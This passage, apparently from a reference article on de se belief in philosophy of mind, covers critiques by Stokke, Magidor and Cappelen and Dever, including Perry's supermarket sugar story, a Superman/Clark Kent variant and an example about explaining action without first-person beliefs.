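| Stalnaker | to at most one centre in each world | no |
| Naumov and Pavlova | to Tal himself, in any world where he is present | no |

### Is "I" a special case?

Other critics doubt that these examples show anything new. Stokke distinguishes two claims they might reject: that nobody can act intentionally without first-person thoughts, and that such thoughts require a change in the usual theory of belief. Magidor (2015), in *The Myth of the De Se*, concentrates on the second claim, especially Lewis's argument for centred worlds.

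Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject both. In their 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical*, they call the two gods "just another instance of Frege's puzzle", according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The puzzle is how someone can believe something about an object under one name but not under another, as with Hesperus and Phosphorus.

Cappelen and Dever illustrate this with Perry's story about following a trail of sugar around a supermarket. Perry wanted to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess, and finally realised that he was that shopper. In their version, someone looks for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess, and keeps walking past Superman. He stops searching when he realises that Superman is Clark Kent. They argue that a theory of belief that can explain this should also be able to explain Perry's story.

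The comparison is less helpful for the gods. To model someone who doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent, we could add a scenario where they are two different people, as Chalmers does for Hesperus and Phosphorus. But Tal knows everything about his world, including who lives where, so the second point in his model can differ from the first only in which god he is. A sceptic who accepts that the gods are possible still needs something that plays the same role as (w, Col).

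Another difference is that people who believe that Clark Kent is making a mess are either all correct or all mistaken, whereas Hume and Heimson seem to share a belief that is true for one of them and false for the other. *The philosophical significance of the De Se* (2017) describes Perry and Lewis as arguing that we must give up one of two assumptions, either that different people can believe the same thing or that the truth of what they believe doesn't vary from person to person. The Superman story gives us no reason to give up either assumption.

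Whether explanations of action need to mention first-person beliefs is a separate dispute. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, defend explanations that don't. Suppose Mike's trousers are on fire. Mike and his friend Andy both believe this, and both want Mike to roll on the ground. Mike rolls and Andy doesn't. According to Cappelen and Dever, this is because only Mike is able to make Mike roll, not because he has a special belief about himself.

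Perry could have straightened his torn sack at any time, so his ability to do so doesn't explain why he stopped searching when he did. Cappelen and Dever could say that he had to learn that the messy shopper was John Perry. But if he had forgotten his own name, he could have learned this and still kept searching the supermarket for John Perry.
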